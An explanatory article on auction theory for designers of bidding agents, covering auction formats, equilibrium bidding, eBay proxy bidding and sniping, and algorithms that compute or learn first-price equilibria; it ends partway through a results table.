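# Auction theory and the design of bidding agents

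## Auctions, bidders' values and what a bidding strategy is

In an auction, competing bids determine who gets the goods and at what price. The Greek historian Herodotus described auctions in Babylon some 2,500 years ago. Governments now use them to sell oil and radio spectrum, and search engines use them to sell advertising space, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics. Auction theory is the branch of economics that studies how bidders behave under a given set of rules, and which rules best serve the seller or the public. Economists usually trace it to William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961).

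A bidding agent is a program that bids on someone's behalf. A simple one raises its bid step by step up to a limit its owner set. A more elaborate one forecasts prices, plans purchases across many sales and adjusts as results come in. In principle auction theory covers both, because the mathematics is the same whether a person or a program chooses the bid. It is less clear how much the theory helps someone writing the program. That depends a good deal on the kind of sale and on how much the bidders know about one another.

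### The formats

Early auction theory dealt with the sale of a single item under four sets of rules. In an ascending, or English, auction, bidders openly raise their bids until nobody will go higher, and the last bidder takes the item at that price. Auction houses sell art this way, and eBay runs a version online. In a descending, or Dutch, auction, the price starts high and drops until someone accepts it. The Aalsmeer flower market in the Netherlands sells around 20 million flowers a day this way.

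In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. Under first-price rules the winner pays its own bid, which is how governments often award contracts and mining leases. Under second-price rules the winner pays the second-highest bid. Economists often call second-price auctions Vickrey auctions, though sellers of collectibles have used them for centuries. When a buyer is looking for the cheapest supplier, the same formats run in reverse and the lowest bid wins.

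The four auction formats form two similar pairs. A bidder in a Dutch auction learns nothing until somebody accepts the price, which ends the sale. Its only decision is the price at which to accept, which is the same decision as choosing a sealed first-price bid. A bidder in an ascending auction who knows exactly what the item is worth to it only has to decide when to drop out. The bidding stops roughly when the last rival drops out, so the winner pays about the second-highest value, as in a second-price auction. This second similarity no longer holds if bidders can learn something about the item by watching when others drop out.

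Many markets sell more than one good, and their rules vary widely (Parsons, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Klein, *Auctions and bidding*). In a simultaneous auction, bidding on several goods is open at the same time, as in the US government's sales of radio licenses since 1994. In a sequential auction, goods are sold one after another, and a bidder has to weigh buying now against waiting. A combinatorial auction accepts bids on packages, so a bidder can offer more for a pair of goods than it would offer for the two separately. In a two-sided market, or double auction, sellers post asking prices and buyers post bids, as on a commodity exchange.

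### What the item is worth

In the standard model, a bidder who wins earns its value for the item minus the price it pays, and a bidder who loses earns zero. With several goods, a bidder's profit is the value of everything it won minus the total it paid.

Theorists distinguish three kinds of value. A bidder has a private value when it knows what the good is worth to it and other people's information would not change that, as when someone wants an opera ticket in order to see the opera. A common value is the same for every bidder, but each can only estimate it before the sale. The usual example is an oil lease. The amount of oil does not depend on who drills for it, but each company has its own seismic tests and therefore its own estimate, which economists call its signal. Interdependent values lie in between, with each bidder's value depending partly on its own information or taste and partly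 on what others know, as with a painting that the buyer enjoys but might also resell.

A bidder's values are not private if seeing a rival's estimate would change its own view of what the item is worth. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concluded that purely private values are rare in practice, since resale matters for so many goods. Yet the theory gives its clearest advice when values are private. An owner can tell an agent a private value, but for a common value the programmer has to build an agent that estimates it and allows for the winner's curse, the tendency for the winner to be a bidder who estimated too high.

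### Strategies

A bid is a number, and a bidding strategy is a function that turns what the bidder knows into bids. In a sealed-bid auction with private values, the function is usually written *b(v)* and gives one bid for every value *v* that the bidder might have. For example, "bid 90 percent of your value" is the strategy *b(v)* = 0.9*v*. In an ascending auction or a market that runs for days, the function has many more inputs, because the bidder also knows the prices so far and perhaps which rivals have dropped out.

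A bidding strategy specifies a bid for every value the bidder might have, not just its actual value, because rivals do not know that value and have to consider what the bidder would do in each case. The definition also suits software, since the same program will run for owners with different values.

The strongest kind of strategy is a dominant one, which does at least as well as any other whatever the rivals do. In a second-price auction with private values, bidding exactly one's value is dominant. Ausubel notes in *Auctions*, a survey of the theory, that this result requires almost nothing beyond private values. It holds whether the bidders are cautious or reckless, similar or different.

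First-price auctions have no dominant strategy. A bidder that offers its full value makes no profit even if it wins, so it should shade, or bid below its value. A lower bid gives it a better price if it wins but a smaller chance of winning. The best trade-off depends on what its rivals bid, so it needs some view of their bids to decide how much to shade.

### Estimating the rivals' bids

A bidder can form that view from rivals' past behaviour. Friedman's *A Competitive-Bidding Strategy* (1956) set out a method for sealed bids that uses the past "bidding patterns" of all possible opponents. According to the operations researcher Yuichi Takano, Friedman's thesis on the subject reputedly earned the first US doctorate in operations research, the application of mathematics to practical decisions.

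In the decision-theoretic approach, the bidder estimates *F(b)*, the probability that the highest rival bid will fall below *b*. It then picks the bid that maximizes (*v* − *b*) × *F(b)*, the profit from winning times the chance of winning.

Suppose a bidder values an item at $100 and is choosing between bids of $60, $70 and $80. In ten earlier sales, its only rival, the same one it faces now, bid below $60 three times, below $70 six times and below $80 eight times. The bidder therefore estimates its chances of winning at 30%, 60% and 80%. The last two columns show what happens if the bidder must also beat a second rival who bids independently and in the same way.

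| Bid | Profit if it wins | Chance against one rival | Average profit | Chance against two rivals | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | 0.30 | $12.00 | 0.09 | $3.60 |
| $70 | $30 | 0.60 | $18.00 | 0.36 | $10.80 |
| $80 | $20 | 0.80 | $16.00 | 0.64 | $12.80 |

Against one rival the best bid is $70. Against two it is $80, even though the item is worth no more than before.

A bidder without data on past sales can base *F* on a reasoned guess. In an example from the textbook *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2015), Bonnie wants a rare book that is worth $150 to her. She thinks her only rival, Clyde, is equally likely to value it at any amount from zero to $200, and that he will bid a fraction of his value that averages nine-tenths. She can calculate *F* from these two beliefs, and her best bid is about $75, which gives her roughly a 42 percent chance of winning and an average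 profit of about $32. If she were unsure of her own value, she could use its average in the formula, but this is not safe in common-value sales, where winning is itself evidence about what the item is worth.

Bonnie can use this method without a theory of how Clyde thinks, because she needs only the distribution of his bids. The weakness is that past bids were made against past opponents. If an agent studies the records and raises its bids from $60 to $70, a rival that begins to lose will consult its own records and respond.

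### Equilibrium

Game theorists ask why rivals bid as they do, assuming that the rivals are also trying to bid well. The basic concept is a best response, the strategy that earns a bidder the most on average against given strategies of its rivals.

Two bidders in a first-price auction each value the item at $100, and each knows that the other does too. Each can bid $60, $70 or $80, and a coin toss breaks ties. If both bid $60, each wins half the time and earns $20 on average. But the best response to $60 is $70, which wins for certain and earns $30. The best response to $70 is $80, which earns $20 for certain, compared with an average of $15 from tying at $70. The best response to $80 is also $80, which earns $10 on average. When both bid $80, neither can gain by changing its bid alone, so their bids form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that are best responses to one another. Both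 bidders are worse off in this equilibrium than if both had bid $60.

Real bidders rarely know each other's values. Vickrey modeled this as a parlor game in which each player draws a card showing what the prize is worth to them. Everyone knows what cards are in the decks, but nobody sees another player's card. A solution is then a set of functions, one for each player, that give a bid for every value the player might draw, rather than a single bid per player. No player can raise its expected gain by switching to a different function while the others keep theirs. In the simplest case, with two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, each bids half its value.

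Economists now call this a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder's strategy is a best response to the others', given its beliefs about their values. The general framework is due to Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Harsanyi was trying to avoid an infinite regress. If I don't know your value, my bid depends on what I believe about it, on what I think you believe about mine, on what I think you think I believe about yours, and so on. Harsanyi treated the game as though it began with a lottery that gives each player its private information. Each player sees only its own result, but they all know the odds. One probability distribution that everybody knows then replaces the endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

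Vickrey observed that a bidder does not need to know its rivals' strategies, only the distribution of bids those strategies produce. In equilibrium, then, every bidder is solving Friedman's problem with the correct *F*. The two approaches differ in the source of *F*, which Friedman would get from records and Vickrey from reasoning about the other bidders.

### What equilibrium assumes

That reasoning needs several assumptions, and each can fail.

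Bidders must have common knowledge of how values are distributed. Each knows the distribution, knows that the others know it, and so on. They must also be rational, and expect each other to be. In the $100 example, a bidder who plays the equilibrium bid of $80 against a stubborn rival who always bids $60 earns $20, when a bid of $70 would have earned $30. They must know how many rivals they face, which the table above shows can change the best bid, and which an agent in an online sale may not find out until the sale is over. (Friedman's method was meant to cope with an unknown number.)

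Finally, the standard models assume risk neutrality, meaning that a bidder cares only about its average profit. A cautious bidder might accept a worse price for a better chance of winning. If the bidder in the table who faces one rival valued each profit at its square root, so that a $40 gain counted only twice as much as a $10 gain, it would bid $80 instead of $70.

Even where all of this holds, there can be more than one equilibrium. MacKie-Mason and Wellman (2006) point out in *Automated Markets and Trading Agents* that "play a Bayes-Nash strategy" is then an incomplete instruction for a program, because someone still has to choose which equilibrium to play.

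Some specialists conclude that bidders should not bother with equilibrium. Rothkopf (2007), in *Decision Analysis*, argued that for bidders in standard sealed-bid auctions "decision theory dominates game theory". *Adversarial Risk Analysis* partly defends equilibrium, arguing that a bidder can calculate the equilibrium bid from her own beliefs about values even if no one else shares them. This removes the need for common knowledge, but the bid is only right for her if the other bidders reason as she does.

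The best-known complaint about common-knowledge assumptions came from Robert Wilson, a founder of auction theory who shared the 2020 Nobel prize for work on auctions. In *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (1987), he wrote that game theory is good at analyzing trading rules, because the participants really do all know them, but is deficient to the extent that it treats other things as common knowledge, such as one player's probability estimates about another's preferences. He expected progress to come from "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge" that a useful analysis requires. In his Nobel lecture, *Strategic Analysis of Auctions* (2021), he still held that an auction design "cannot depend on the common knowledge assumed" in exploratory game theory, which can only indicate the participants' incentives.

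Other economists took up the program, which they call the Wilson doctrine. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, agreed that the literature "assumes too much common knowledge" and studied which market rules still work when designers assume less of it. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2013), in *Robust Virtual Implementation*, studied a middle case where the designer can rule out some of the beliefs participants might hold about each other, but knows nothing about their beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. This work mostly helps people who write the rules of a market. It is less useful to someone building a bidder, who usually has to take the rules as they are.

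Markets with many goods often have no equilibrium formula for bidding. MacKie-Mason and Wellman describe the games that realistic markets produce as analytically intractable, and found that much of what researchers know about bidding in them comes from computer simulations and tournaments between agents. After several years of running and entering such tournaments, Wellman, Greenwald and Stone (2008) concluded in *Book Announcement* that real markets are too complex for abstract modeling alone. They recommended that designers build and test agents for one specific market, then check which methods also work in others.

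## Second-price auctions and eBay's proxy bidder

A bidder with a private value in a sealed second-price auction should bid exactly that value. A program can do this once its owner supplies the number, so its designer needs neither records of past bids nor an equilibrium calculation. eBay's automatic bidding is based on this result, but many users ignore the company's advice on how to use it, some for good reasons.

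### Why bidding one's value is dominant

Suppose an item is worth $100 to a bidder. The bidder wins if it bids more than the highest rival bid, and it then pays that rival bid, so the other rival bids don't affect its profit. The table shows the profit from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | Bid $80 | Bid $100 | Bid $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| $90 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
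| $110 | $0 | $0 | −$10 |
| $130 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If a bidder values an item at $100, bidding $80 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $80 and $100. The bidder then loses an item it could have bought for less than its value. Bidding $120 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $100 and $120, and the bidder then wins but pays more than its value. The same reasoning applies to any value and any other bid, so bidding one's value is a dominant strategy.

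In a second-price auction, a bidder does best to bid its true value because its own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Bidding lower only reduces the chance of winning, whereas in a first-price auction it also reduces the price the winner pays. Ausubel adds that the bidder would not want to change its bid even if it could see all the others first. The bidder therefore doesn't need to know the probability *F(b)*, which Friedman's method has to estimate.

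A similar argument explains why an ascending auction with private values has the same outcome. At a price of $90, the bidder in the example should stay in, since it might win at $91 and can still leave at $100 at no loss. Above $100 it can only win at a loss, so it should leave when the price reaches its value, whatever the others do. If three bidders value the item at $100, $70 and $40, the winner pays about $70 in either kind of auction.

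### How the proxy bidder works

On eBay, a user enters a maximum bid, and the program bids only enough to keep that user in the lead (eBay, *Automatic bidding*). Greenwald, in *Game Theory and the Design of Electronic Markets*, describes these proxy bidders, which are very simple, as autonomous bidding agents.

Suppose bidding starts at $10 and rises in steps of $1. Ann enters a maximum of $100. The program bids $10 for her and keeps her maximum secret. Ben enters $30, and the program immediately raises Ann's bid to $31. Ben tries again with $60, and Ann's bid goes to $61. If nobody else bids, Ann wins and pays $61. If Cara enters $150, she takes the lead at $101, and eBay tells Ann that someone has outbid her so she can decide whether to raise her maximum.

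The price is therefore one step above the second-highest maximum, or equal to the highest maximum if that is lower. If all users enter their true values, the result is the same as in a second-price auction, to within one step.

Because of that step, the proof does not hold exactly. If Ann knew that Ben's maximum was $60, she could enter $60.01 and pay that instead of $61. But she can never save more than one step this way, as Ockenfels and Roth point out in *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions* (2006), and she risks losing the item if she guesses wrong.

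eBay has long advised users to enter their true maximum early and leave the rest to the program. In 1999 it told them that anyone who did so should be "at worst, ambivalent" about losing, because the winner had simply been willing to pay more.

### Bidding in the last seconds

Many users instead wait until the auction is about to end, which is known as sniping. Roth and Ockenfels studied why in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, which compares eBay with the auctions that Amazon ran at the time. Both sites used proxy bidding. eBay's auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon's continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid.

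The economists collected data on 480 auctions that ended between October 1999 and January 2000, with 2,279 bidders. eBay and Amazon each had 120 auctions for computers and 120 for antiques. Because an Amazon auction could not end within ten minutes of a bid, they timed each Amazon bid against when the auction would have closed without it. The table shows the share of auctions in which the last bid came within a given time of the close.

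| Time before the close | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Last hour | 68% | 23% |
| Last 10 minutes | 55% | 11% |
| Last 5 minutes | 50% | 3% |
| Last minute | 37% | 0.4% |
| Last 10 seconds | 12% | 0% |

eBay and Amazon both let users leave feedback on one another, and the number of ratings a bidder has is a rough measure of their trading experience. Bidders with more ratings bid later on eBay but, if anything, earlier on Amazon.

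This difference is hard to explain by habit alone, because procrastination and search pages that list the auctions ending soonest should affect bidders equally on both sites. But buyers and sellers chose which site to use, so the comparison does not prove that the closing rule caused it.

Late bidding is also risky because a bid can arrive after the auction closes. Roth and Ockenfels sent a questionnaire to 368 eBay users who had bid in the last minute of an auction, and about a fifth replied. Of these, 86% had at least once started a bid that arrived too late. Automated bids also failed. eSnipe, which places bids for its users in the final seconds, reported that 4.5% of its late bids failed in September 2000.

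### Why bidders wait

Ockenfels and Roth proved that an eBay auction with a fixed close has no dominant strategy, even with private values. For example, a bidder with a value of $100 might face either of two rivals who open at the $10 minimum. One never bids again, and the other raises its bid whenever someone outbids it, up to $150. The bidder cannot tell from the auction which rival it faces.

Suppose a last-second bid has an 80% chance of arriving. Against the rival who never returns, the bidder does best by entering $100 early, which wins at $11 and earns $89. Waiting until the last second would earn $71.20 on average. Against the persistent rival, entering $100 early earns nothing, because the rival bids higher. A last-second bid leaves that rival no time to respond, so it wins at $11 if it arrives and earns $71.20 on average.

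The choice between the two plans depends on how common persistent rivals are. If late bids fail 4.5% of the time, as eSnipe reported, waiting earns more on average when more than 4.5% of rivals are persistent.

Bidders on eBay sometimes raise their bids step by step, even though a program will do it for them. Some newcomers seem to think that eBay works like a traditional auction, in which the winner pays their own last bid. Others may become more attached to the item as the auction goes on. Be Connected's *How to bid at an eBay auction*, an Australian government guide, warns that the program often outbids small manual bids instantly.

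Sniping could also occur when nobody makes this mistake, because some late bids fail to arrive. Suppose two bidders both value an item at $100, the minimum price is $10, and each late bid has an 80% chance of arriving. If both enter $100 early, the price goes to $100 and neither earns anything. If both wait, each has a 16% chance of being the only one whose bid arrives, which would earn that bidder $90. Each bidder's expected profit is therefore $14.40. Neither wants to bid early, since the other would respond at once with its full value. Ockenfels and Roth showed that waiting is an equilibrium for both bidders. It amounts to tacit collusion against the seller, who receives only the minimum price or nothing 36% of the time.

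The remaining explanation for late bidding is that an early bid can reveal information. An antiques dealer can recognize a genuine piece, while a collector who would pay more for it cannot. If the dealer bids early, the collector learns that the piece is genuine and outbids the dealer, so the dealer bids late. A collector who bids without this information would win every fake, but would win genuine pieces only when the dealer's late bid failed to arrive. If a genuine piece is worth $100 to the collector, the minimum bid is $10 and 80% of late bids arrive, this strategy loses money on average when more than about 64% of the pieces are fakes.

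### What the evidence supports

*An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) reports a laboratory test of the closing rules. Pairs of participants bid for imaginary goods with private values between $6 and $10, and the experimenters paid the winner their value minus the price in cash. The two could bid back and forth for as long as they liked, and then each could make one final bid. Under one version of eBay's rules, final bids had an 80% chance of arriving. Under another, they always arrived. Under Amazon's rules, they had an 80% chance of arriving, and a final bid that arrived reopened the bidding.

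In all three versions, about 40% of participants made final bids in the first auction. By the eighteenth, the share had fallen to about 10% under Amazon's rules. Under eBay's rules, it had risen to 50% when final bids might not go through, and to 80% when they always did.

The experimenters assigned participants to the rules at random, so the closing rule alone can account for the pattern on the two sites. Sniping was also more common when final bids always arrived, at 80% compared with 50%, as one would expect if people were sniping to avoid bidding wars with step-by-step rivals. If tacit collusion were the main motive, sniping should have been rarer in that condition, because tacit collusion works only if some late bids fail.

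Data from eBay also support this. Ockenfels and Roth examined another 308 auctions from October 2000, in which 38% of bidders bid more than once. Those who bid repeatedly had less feedback on average than the others, and they bid more often when others in the same auction were also bidding repeatedly. In the earlier survey, most of those who planned their late bids wrote that they wanted to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down.

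The evidence that bidders snipe to hide their expertise is weaker. In the original sample, 59% of eBay's antiques auctions had a bid in the last five minutes, compared with 40% of its computer auctions, and about a tenth of survey respondents mentioned protecting their expertise as a reason for bidding late. But the gap between the two categories had disappeared in the October 2000 data. Ockenfels and Roth suggest that dealers may have moved to a new eBay site for fine art and collectibles. The laboratory results show that sniping can be common even when bidders have no expertise to hide, though dealers may well have this additional reason to snipe.

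Sniping, or bidding in an auction's last seconds, affects the timing of bids more than their size. Once bidders have no time left to respond, an eBay auction is a sealed second-price auction. In laboratory experiments under eBay's rules, experienced participants typically ended up bidding very close to their values. A sniping program therefore has to do little more than enter its user's limit with the proxy bidder just before the auction ends. In an example from eSnipe's *How much do you bid for me?*, an auction shows a price of $20, and the leader has a hidden maximum of $22. eSnipe enters its user's limit of $90 three seconds before the end, and the user wins for $23.

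Sniping makes the current price a poor guide to the final one. In laboratory auctions, the price before the final bids was more than 90% of the eventual price under Amazon's rules, but less than half of it under eBay's rules with safe final bids. An agent that forecasts prices from the bidding so far would have to allow for sniping.

eBay has now begun to drop the fixed close. According to Morton, in *Say Goodbye To Sniping?*, it announced that from August 17, 2026, a bid in the final minute of any auction on its Australian site would reset the clock to 60 seconds. At the time, its help pages in the United States and several other countries still described the extension as a limited test. eBay told sellers that its trials had brought more bidding and, in many cases, higher prices for sought-after items. eBay was promoting the change, but the laboratory results also showed slightly higher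 prices under Amazon's rules. With an extended close, a program gains little by waiting, and entering the true maximum early becomes sensible again.

### When the rule holds

Bidding one's value is the right rule only if the bidder wants a single good, or at least one whose worth to it does not depend on what else it wins. The value must also be private, and the agent's owner must know it. Someone unsure what a used camera is worth to them may learn from other people's bids, but a fixed maximum does not adjust to what they learn.

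The case for bidding one's full value also depends on there being no further auctions for the same good. If an identical camera will probably sell for $60 tomorrow, it makes no sense for a buyer who values the camera at $100 to pay $95 today. Stryszowska (2004) showed in *Late and Multiple Bidding in Competing Second Price Internet Auctions* that both sniping and repeated bidding can be rational when a buyer is choosing among several auctions.

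Finally, the seller must be honest. *Explaining shill bidding* (Rijo, 2026) defines shill bidding as bidding by the seller or an accomplice who has no intention of buying, in order to raise the price. If Ann has entered $100 and her only real rival stopped at $30, an accomplice who enters $90 raises her price from $31 to $91. Bidding at the last second protects her if the auction has a fixed closing time, because the accomplice has no time to react, but not if late bids extend the auction.

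The proof assumed that the highest rival bid stays the same whatever the bidder does. A dishonest seller in a sealed second-price auction could open the envelopes, see a bid of $100 and invent another of $99. The winner would then pay almost what it bid, as in a first-price auction, so a bidder who expects this should bid less than the item is worth to it.

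## First-price sealed bids and programs that compute equilibrium

A program that bids in a second-price auction needs only its owner's value, but in a first-price auction it also needs an estimate of what its rivals will bid. There is a formula for the equilibrium bid when bidders' private values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Real auctions often violate one of these conditions, and in recent years researchers have written programs that compute the equilibrium instead.

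### Deriving the equilibrium bid

Suppose *n* bidders each draw a value from the same distribution, and each knows only its own. Let *G(v)* be the probability that every rival's value is below *v*. The aim is to find a strategy *b(v)* that increases with *v* and is a best response when every rival also uses it.

Consider a bidder with value *v* that bids as if its value were *x*. It bids *b(x)* and beats the others if all their values are below *x*, so its average profit is

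(*v* − *b(x)*) × *G(x)*

Raising *x* a little makes the bidder win slightly more often, which is worth *v* × *G′(x)*, where *G′* is the rate at which *G* rises. It also raises the bidder's average payment, *b(x)* × *G(x)*. At the best *x* the two effects cancel. In equilibrium the best *x* has to be the true value *v*, and this gives the first-order condition:

d/d*v* [*b(v)* × *G(v)*] = *v* × *G′(v)*

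Adding up both sides from zero to *v* gives the solution:

*b(v)* = (1/*G(v)*) ∫₀ᵛ *y* *G′(y)* d*y*

The right-hand side is the average of the highest rival value, given that this value is below *v*. The bidder should assume that it has the highest value and bid the runner-up's expected value on that assumption. No other bid does better, because raising *x* adds more value than cost while *x* is below *v*, and more cost than value once *x* is above *v*. Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, note that under mild conditions this is the only equilibrium.

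If values are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, and all *n* − 1 rivals have values below *v*, the highest rival value averages (*n* − 1)/*n* times *v*. Bidders therefore bid half their value in an auction with two bidders, two-thirds with three and nine-tenths with ten.

If three bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, the formula gives a bid of 40 for a bidder whose value is 60. The table compares this bid with two others, assuming that both rivals bid two-thirds of their values.

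| Bid | Wins if both rivals' values are below | Chance of winning | Profit if it wins | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 0.2025 | 30 | 6.075 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.36 | 20 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 75 | 0.5625 | 10 | 5.625 |

Small errors cost very little. A bid of 39 earns 7.19, only 0.2 percent less than the best bid of 40. A bid of 40 is also still the best response if both rivals bid half their values instead of two-thirds, or any other fixed fraction above two-fifths. This result depends on values being evenly spread.

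### Revenue equivalence

If the same three bidders meet in a second-price auction, the bidder with a value of 60 now bids 60. It still wins when both rivals' values are below 60, which happens 36 percent of the time. It then pays the higher of those two values, which averages 40, so its average profit is again 7.2.

The seller's average revenue is also the same under both rules. The highest of three values averages 75, and under first-price rules the winner pays two-thirds of its value, or 50 on average. Under second-price rules the seller receives the second-highest value, which also averages 50.

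The derivation above explains why, since it used the bidder's average payment but never the rule that determines it. In any auction where the bidder with the highest value wins, that average payment must rise with *v* at the rate *v* × *G′(v)*. If a bidder with a value of zero also pays nothing, the average payment at every value is the same in all such auctions. Economists call this result revenue equivalence. It covers even an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. The bidder with a value of 60 would bid 14.40 there, which equals the average payment from a 36 percent chance of paying 40.

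The result concerns averages only. In this example the first-price winner never pays more than 66.67, while a second-price winner sometimes pays almost 100.

### Where the formulas stop

Risk aversion is the mildest complication. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2022), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, assume that a cautious bidder values a profit at that profit raised to a power between zero and one. Suppose all three bidders value a profit at its square root, and let *G* be the chance of beating two rivals. The bid that maximizes the square root of the profit times *G* also maximizes the profit times *G*², and *G*² is the chance of beating four rivals. Each therefore bids as if there were five bidders, so a bidder with a value of 60 bids 48. The seller's average revenue rises from 50 to 60. In a second-price auction it stays at 50, because bidding one's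 value is dominant for cautious bidders too, so revenue equivalence fails. Economists often use risk aversion to explain why real bidders in first-price auctions bid more than the risk-neutral formula predicts. Treating three cautious bidders as five works only with the power function and the first-price rule, though, and no equilibrium was known for cautious bidders in an all-pay auction until Bichler and colleagues computed one.

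Unequal bidders cause more trouble, because each needs its own strategy. Suppose one bidder's value is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the other's between 0 and 200. Let *v₁(b)* and *v₂(b)* be the values at which the two bidders bid *b*. Their first-order conditions are

*v₂′(b)* / *v₂(b)* = 1 / (*v₁(b)* − *b*) and *v₁′(b)* / *v₁(b)* = 1 / (*v₂(b)* − *b*)

Each equation contains both unknown functions, so the equations have to be solved together. This is one of the few cases with an exact solution. At a value of 60, the weaker bidder bids about 32.4 and the stronger one about 28.2. The weaker bidder shades less because it faces a tougher rival. Its bid of 32.4 would beat a stronger bidder who values the item at 65 and bids about 30.3, so the item would go to the bidder who values it less.

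*Learning Equilibria in Asymmetric Auction Games* notes that different classes of bidders are visible in most real auction markets. In *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria*, Heymann and Mertikopoulos (2026) date the first general numerical method for unequal bidders to 1994. That method and most of its successors solve linked equations like those above, and the solutions tend to be numerically unstable.

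Those methods also require independent values. Heymann and Mertikopoulos give an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether two bidders both draw their values from the range 0 to 2/3 or from 1/3 to 1. A bidder with a value of 0.8 knows that its rival's value is at least 1/3, while one with a value of 0.2 knows that its rival's is at most 2/3. The chance that a given bid wins therefore depends on the bidder's own value, so a single function *G* can't describe the competition.

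Finally, real bids come in steps, while the formula allows any amount. If only certain bids are possible, an equilibrium consists of the values at which a bidder switches from one allowed bid to the next. A different problem arises when only certain values are possible. Suppose two bidders each value an item at either 0 or 100, with equal probability. If a bidder with a value of 100 always made the same bid, its rival could win by bidding slightly more. In equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 100 therefore picks its bid at random between 0 and 50, with probabilities that make every bid in that range earn 50 on average. A strategy then has to give a set of probabilities for each value instead of a single bid.

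### How hard equilibrium is to compute

Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Several results suggest that first-price equilibria fail this test in general. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions*, summarize them:

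- If bidders may hold different beliefs about the same rival, the problem is PPAD-hard, which means at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in games generally. Nobody knows a fast method for that.
- It is also PPAD-hard when bidders share the same beliefs, but only with an unusual rule for breaking ties.
- If values come from a finite list, it is NP-hard when beliefs differ or when values can be correlated in any way. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

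None of these results covers the most ordinary case with unequal bidders, where values are independent, beliefs are shared and ties are broken at random. They are also worst-case results, so a particular auction may still be easy to solve.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for computing an equilibrium when bidders draw independent values from the same continuous distribution and choose from a finite list of bids. It needs only modestly more time for each extra digit of accuracy, whereas earlier methods could take exponentially longer as the user asked for more.

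The algorithm can reconstruct the whole equilibrium from one number, the average profit of a bidder with the highest possible value. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 100 and can bid only 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80. Suppose also that the initial guess is a profit of 50 for a bidder whose value is 100. A bid of 60 or 80 cannot earn that much, so this bidder bids 40. To earn exactly 50, the bidder must win five times in six, which happens if bidders switch from 20 to 40 at a value of 66.67. Both bids must earn the same at that value, so the switch from 0 to 20 must happen at 28.57. Repeating this step gives the value at which bidders start to bid 0, which must itself be 0 if the guess is correct.

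| Guessed profit at a value of 100 | Switch from 20 to 40 | Switch from 0 to 20 | Start bidding 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 63.33 | 24.62 | below zero, which is impossible |
| 50 | 66.67 | 28.57 | 0 |
| 51 | 70.00 | 32.00 | 6.25 |

If the guess is too low, the last step has no solution, and if it is too high, a gap remains at the bottom. The program can therefore repeatedly halve the range of possible guesses until the gap almost vanishes. Most of the proof shows that the switching points change smoothly with the guess, since otherwise the search could skip the answer.

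### Solvers that learn by self-play

Martin Bichler's group at the Technical University of Munich instead built programs that start from arbitrary strategies and improve them through simulated play. These programs have weaker guarantees but handle many more kinds of auction.

The group's first method, neural pseudogradient ascent, represents a bidding strategy as a neural network that turns a value or signal into a bid. In *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks*, Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues let copies of the network bid against one another in large batches of simulated auctions and adjust the network to earn more.

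Standard neural network training fails in first-price auctions. Suppose an agent with a value of 60 bids 40. If the highest rival bid was 35, bidding one cent less would have earned one cent more. If it was 45, bidding one cent less would have made no difference. Standard training adjusts the network using comparisons like these, so it lowers bids until every bidder bids zero. It leaves out the rare auctions in which the highest rival bid was within a cent of 40, where the lower bid would have lost a profit of 20. Bichler and colleagues instead make many small random changes to the whole network, measure how much each version earns over a batch of auctions, and move the network toward the changes that earned more.

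All bidders share one network, so every improvement raises the same objective. This process provably reaches a local equilibrium, in which no bidder gains from a small change of strategy. Experimenters then have to check whether a large change would help.

The second method, simultaneous online dual averaging, uses no neural networks. It replaces the ranges of values and bids with 64 points each. A strategy is a 64 by 64 table in which each entry is the probability that the bidder has a given value and makes a given bid. Each row sums to the probability of its value. The table can represent random bidding as well as a smooth bid function.

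In each round the program works out how much every bid would earn, on average, against the rivals' current tables. In the group's baseline version, it then multiplies each bid's probability by an exponential function of that profit and rescales the row to sum to 1. If the bidder with a value of 60 in the first table is equally likely to bid 30, 40 or 50, one update with a step size of 0.5 changes the probabilities from 33 percent each to about 28, 49 and 23 percent. All the bidders update at the same time, so the profits change from round to round.

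The program measures how close a strategy is to equilibrium by finding the best response to the rivals' current strategies and calculating how much more that response would earn. This difference, called the utility loss, is zero in an exact equilibrium. The program stops when the loss is below 0.01 percent of the bidder's profit, or after 1,000 rounds. Where the true equilibrium is known, the group also reports how far the computed bids are from the equilibrium bids on average.

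Bichler and colleagues tested both methods on a first-price auction with two bidders whose signals are correlated. In equilibrium, each bidder bids two-thirds of its signal, and bids range from 0 to 1.33. The table also includes fictitious play, an older method in which each bidder repeatedly responds to the average of its rivals' past bids.

| Method | Running time | Profit lost against equilibrium rivals | Typical error in the bid |
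|---|---|---|---|
| Dual averaging on the grid | 15–16 seconds | 0.2% | 0.014 |
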